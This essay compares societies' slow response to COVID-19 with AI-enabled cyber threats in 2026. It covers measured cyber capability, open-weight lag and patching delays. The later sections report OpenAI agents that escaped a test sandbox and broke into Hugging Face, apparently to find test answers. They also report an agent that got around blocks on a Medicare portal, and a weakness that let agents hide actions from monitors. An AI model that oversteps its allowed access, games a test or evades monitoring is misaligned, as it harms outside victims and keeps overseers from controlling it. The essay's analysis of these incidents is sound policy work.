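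People also need to see a threat before they fear it. HIV spread for years before doctors noticed it, because the infection takes so long to make people ill. If a virus killed slowly but spread easily through the air, people who waited for deaths before taking precautions would act far too late.

The premise therefore depends on the others. Societies could probably withstand an outbreak of a much deadlier virus if they noticed it early and acted at once, as they did with SARS. Many countries learned from the first wave of COVID-19 in 2020, but societies could not count on doing the same with a much deadlier virus.

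### Cyberattacks and the time defenders need

AISI measures models' cyber ability by the length of the tasks they can complete on their own 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with an estimate of eight months made three months earlier. The faster rate raises a year's growth in task length from less than threefold to almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in the spring, then did much better than either trend predicted.

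The estimates are uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. They also measure what models can do in tests, so this doubling time is not directly comparable with the three days it took early COVID-19 cases to double. The number of attacks could grow much faster than models' abilities improve, or hardly grow if defences hold.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the network, and it was beaten the first time it was used. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI said it had no evidence that progress would slow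 down.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, nobody was watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

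How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on when such abilities become available to everyone. Companies can monitor and ban users of closed models, but nobody can do that with open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and about seven months earlier on simulated attacks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer estimate than AISI's 2026 figures. The gap may widen after a sudden advance. British and American testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in July 2026, was still well below the newest closed models (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*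 (2026)).

If the lag stays at four to seven months, anyone may be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra during the first half of 2027. What defenders can do by then depends on how quickly they fix, or patch, flaws in their software:

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Lag between closed and open-weight models | 4–7 months |
| Median time for an organisation to patch a serious flaw completely | 43 days |
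| Time to fix half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions found in suppliers' cloud accounts | Almost 8 months |
| The NCSC's advice for dealing with flaws in systems exposed to the internet | Hours, not days |

The two middle rows come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which uses data from October 2024 to November 2025. Going by the median, an organisation has ample time to patch a known flaw before open-weight models catch up, but a large group never finishes patching. In 2025, organisations completely patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to patch.

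Finding security flaws faster helps defenders only if they can also repair them faster. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that the speed of repair now limits defenders, and that some flaw-reporting programs have closed because they could not keep up with the reports. Testing laboratories that were short of chemicals had the same problem in 2020, because buying more machines did not let them run more tests.

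Attackers can also gain time without defenders becoming any slower. An organisation is exposed for roughly

days exposed = days to patch − days until attackers can use the flaw

An organization that takes 43 days to patch a newly published flaw is exposed for 13 days if attackers need 30 days to work out how to use it. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, the organization is exposed for 40 days.

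### Where software defence is faster than vaccination

Defenders still have advantages that health services lack. A company can write a patch within days and copy it at no cost, so countries don't have to wait for supplies as they did for vaccines. It can test the patch on thousands of machines right away, whereas COVID-19 vaccine trials had to wait for participants to fall ill. Phones and browsers install updates automatically, often within days of release. Defenders with early access to the best models can also look for flaws before attackers do, whereas nobody could have vaccinated people against COVID-19 before the virus existed.

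But a patch protects only those who install it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. As a result, hardly anyone had the fix during the roughly eight months before the disclosure.

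Hospitals and small public agencies are in a worse position. A hospital scanner may run on software that its maker no longer supports, or need the maker's approval for any change, and the hospital cannot easily switch it off while patients need it. A small agency may have no security staff. The NCSC advises organisations to take systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). That advice is sensible for a forgotten website but could be dangerous if a hospital has no replacement for the system. Patches also don't prevent staff mistakes, which Verizon calls a chronic source of breaches in health care.

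Unpatched systems matter more than unvaccinated people do in an epidemic. An epidemic shrinks once enough people are immune, so vaccinated people indirectly protect others. Patches have a similar effect against worms, but an attacker who has chosen a particular hospital needs only one way in. A patch can also increase the danger for those who delay installing it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

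Until late 2025, attackers mostly used AI for familiar methods. Verizon found that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malicious programs it observed used uncommon techniques, so existing defences still applied. The models in AISI's December test devised new techniques as they went. If criminals get the same ability, defences that react to known attacks will lose their effectiveness as quickly as antibody drugs did. General defences such as backups, separated networks and round-the-clock monitoring will then matter more. Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice was new, but organisations now needed to follow it more urgently.

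### Unauthorised actions by AI systems in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models got out of the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. The previous month, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

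The Hugging Face dates come from Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*. Most of the Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released by the Australian parliament. Numbers in brackets are days since the start of each event.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
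| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI discovers it | 19 July (8) | By 12 August (54 at most) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (9) | 10 September (83) |
| The public learns who was responsible | 21 July (10) | 24 September (97) |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it the week before OpenAI came forward. It suspected an AI agent but did not know whose (WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026)). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the Australian government's systems had failed to detect the breach of its health portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

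OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed records of billions of test and training runs. It then waited about four weeks before emailing a public address for security tip-offs. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). They confirmed the problem five days after the email arrived, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. As in Wuhan, the information existed for weeks before it reached the people who needed it, and much of the delay was organisational. But doctors outside the laboratories in Wuhan could see that something was wrong, whereas the Australian government had no visible victims to alert it and depended entirely on OpenAI to tell it.

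This slow response was tolerable only because the harm was small and did not grow. The agent obtained health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", and the portal was an old one that the government now wants to replace (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). An agent that copied itself or kept its access for 83 days could have done far more damage.

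By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, also found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Unlike a virus, a capable AI system might interfere with the records people rely on to detect it.

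Experts disagree about what these incidents mean. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told WVPE that describing the Hugging Face attack as an AI "gone rogue" deflects some criticism from OpenAI, because people decided to switch off the safeguards. OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). Both explanations can be true, but Cools's is more useful for policy because it means that a few developers could prevent many such incidents cheaply by isolating their tests properly.

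### Whether the 2026 pauses resemble March 2020

By 18 August OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. That was 30 days after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

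OpenAI's response resembled the response to the pandemic in March 2020. OpenAI knew its models were good at hacking because it was testing that ability, but it took its strongest measures only after they had attacked another company. The second incident, a month after the first pause, also resembles the autumn of 2020, when governments that had controlled the virus in the spring let it return. In both cases, visible harm prompted the reaction. The Medicare breach came first but prompted no response at the time because nobody knew about it.

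The two cases also differ in important ways. A government that waited a week in March 2020 faced about five times as many infections, whereas nothing suggests that the harm from OpenAI's agents was doubling. A company can switch off its own models, and a pause does the public far less harm than a lockdown. OpenAI also used the September pause well. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments, fixed the flaws they found and then resumed. Britain, by contrast, entered its first lockdown with no plan for ending it.

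The weakness of these pauses is that OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It told METR and Redwood Research that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October. A pause by one company also doesn't affect models that others are training or that people have already downloaded. AISI's December results show no sign that the pauses slowed the growth of cyber abilities.

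Krakovna warned in 2020 that institutions might waste the warning signs that gradual AI progress provides. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and changed its behaviour, which many governments did not do in February 2020. Australia has set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If abilities keep growing at the rate AISI measured, agents will be considerably more capable by the time such a law takes effect.

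### Too slow, or too neglected

The pandemic may show that societies adapt too slowly for the worst threats AI could enable. It may instead show the effects of years of neglect, in which case serious investment in resilience would have changed the outcome. To judge between these readings, it helps to separate the delays that preparation could have removed from those it could not.

The virus spread for about five weeks before anyone could realistically have noticed it, and the large vaccine trials needed more than three months to give a result. Better planning would have shortened these delays only a little. But the records of South Korea and New Zealand suggest that planning could have prevented most of the delay in testing in Britain and the United States, the shortage of protective equipment and much of the indecision of February 2020. With a virus as deadly as this one, these avoidable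 failures caused much of the harm, so neglect explains more of the toll than any natural limit on how fast societies can adapt.

For a much deadlier pathogen, the unavoidable delays could cause a catastrophe even in a well-prepared country, which is a reason to stop such an outbreak before it starts. The controls on materials that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend would help, and limits on the most dangerous biological abilities of AI models might too, if governments could enforce them. Kapoor and Narayanan's general case against nonproliferation is weaker here, because delaying the spread of these abilities by even a few months could be worthwhile while the controls on materials are incomplete.

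The neglect reading fits cyberattacks best. Most of the necessary tools exist, patches can reach millions of machines in a day, and the organisations most at risk are those that nobody has paid to protect. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that do not invest in resilience will end up taking extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. Britain's early lack of testing similarly made lockdowns more likely. Critics can answer that four months is little time to bring hospitals and local councils up to the required standard, especially since the median organisation took longer to patch serious flaws in 2025 than in 2024.

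Both readings fit the unauthorised actions of 2026 less well, because the victims could do little to adapt. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but could not identify its source, and Australia did not know there was anything to respond to. In both cases the developer had the records, the power to stop the agents and the first opportunity to warn others. Society can still prepare, for example by requiring developers to report such incidents within days and giving them a contact available at any hour, but these measures work only if developers monitor their own systems.
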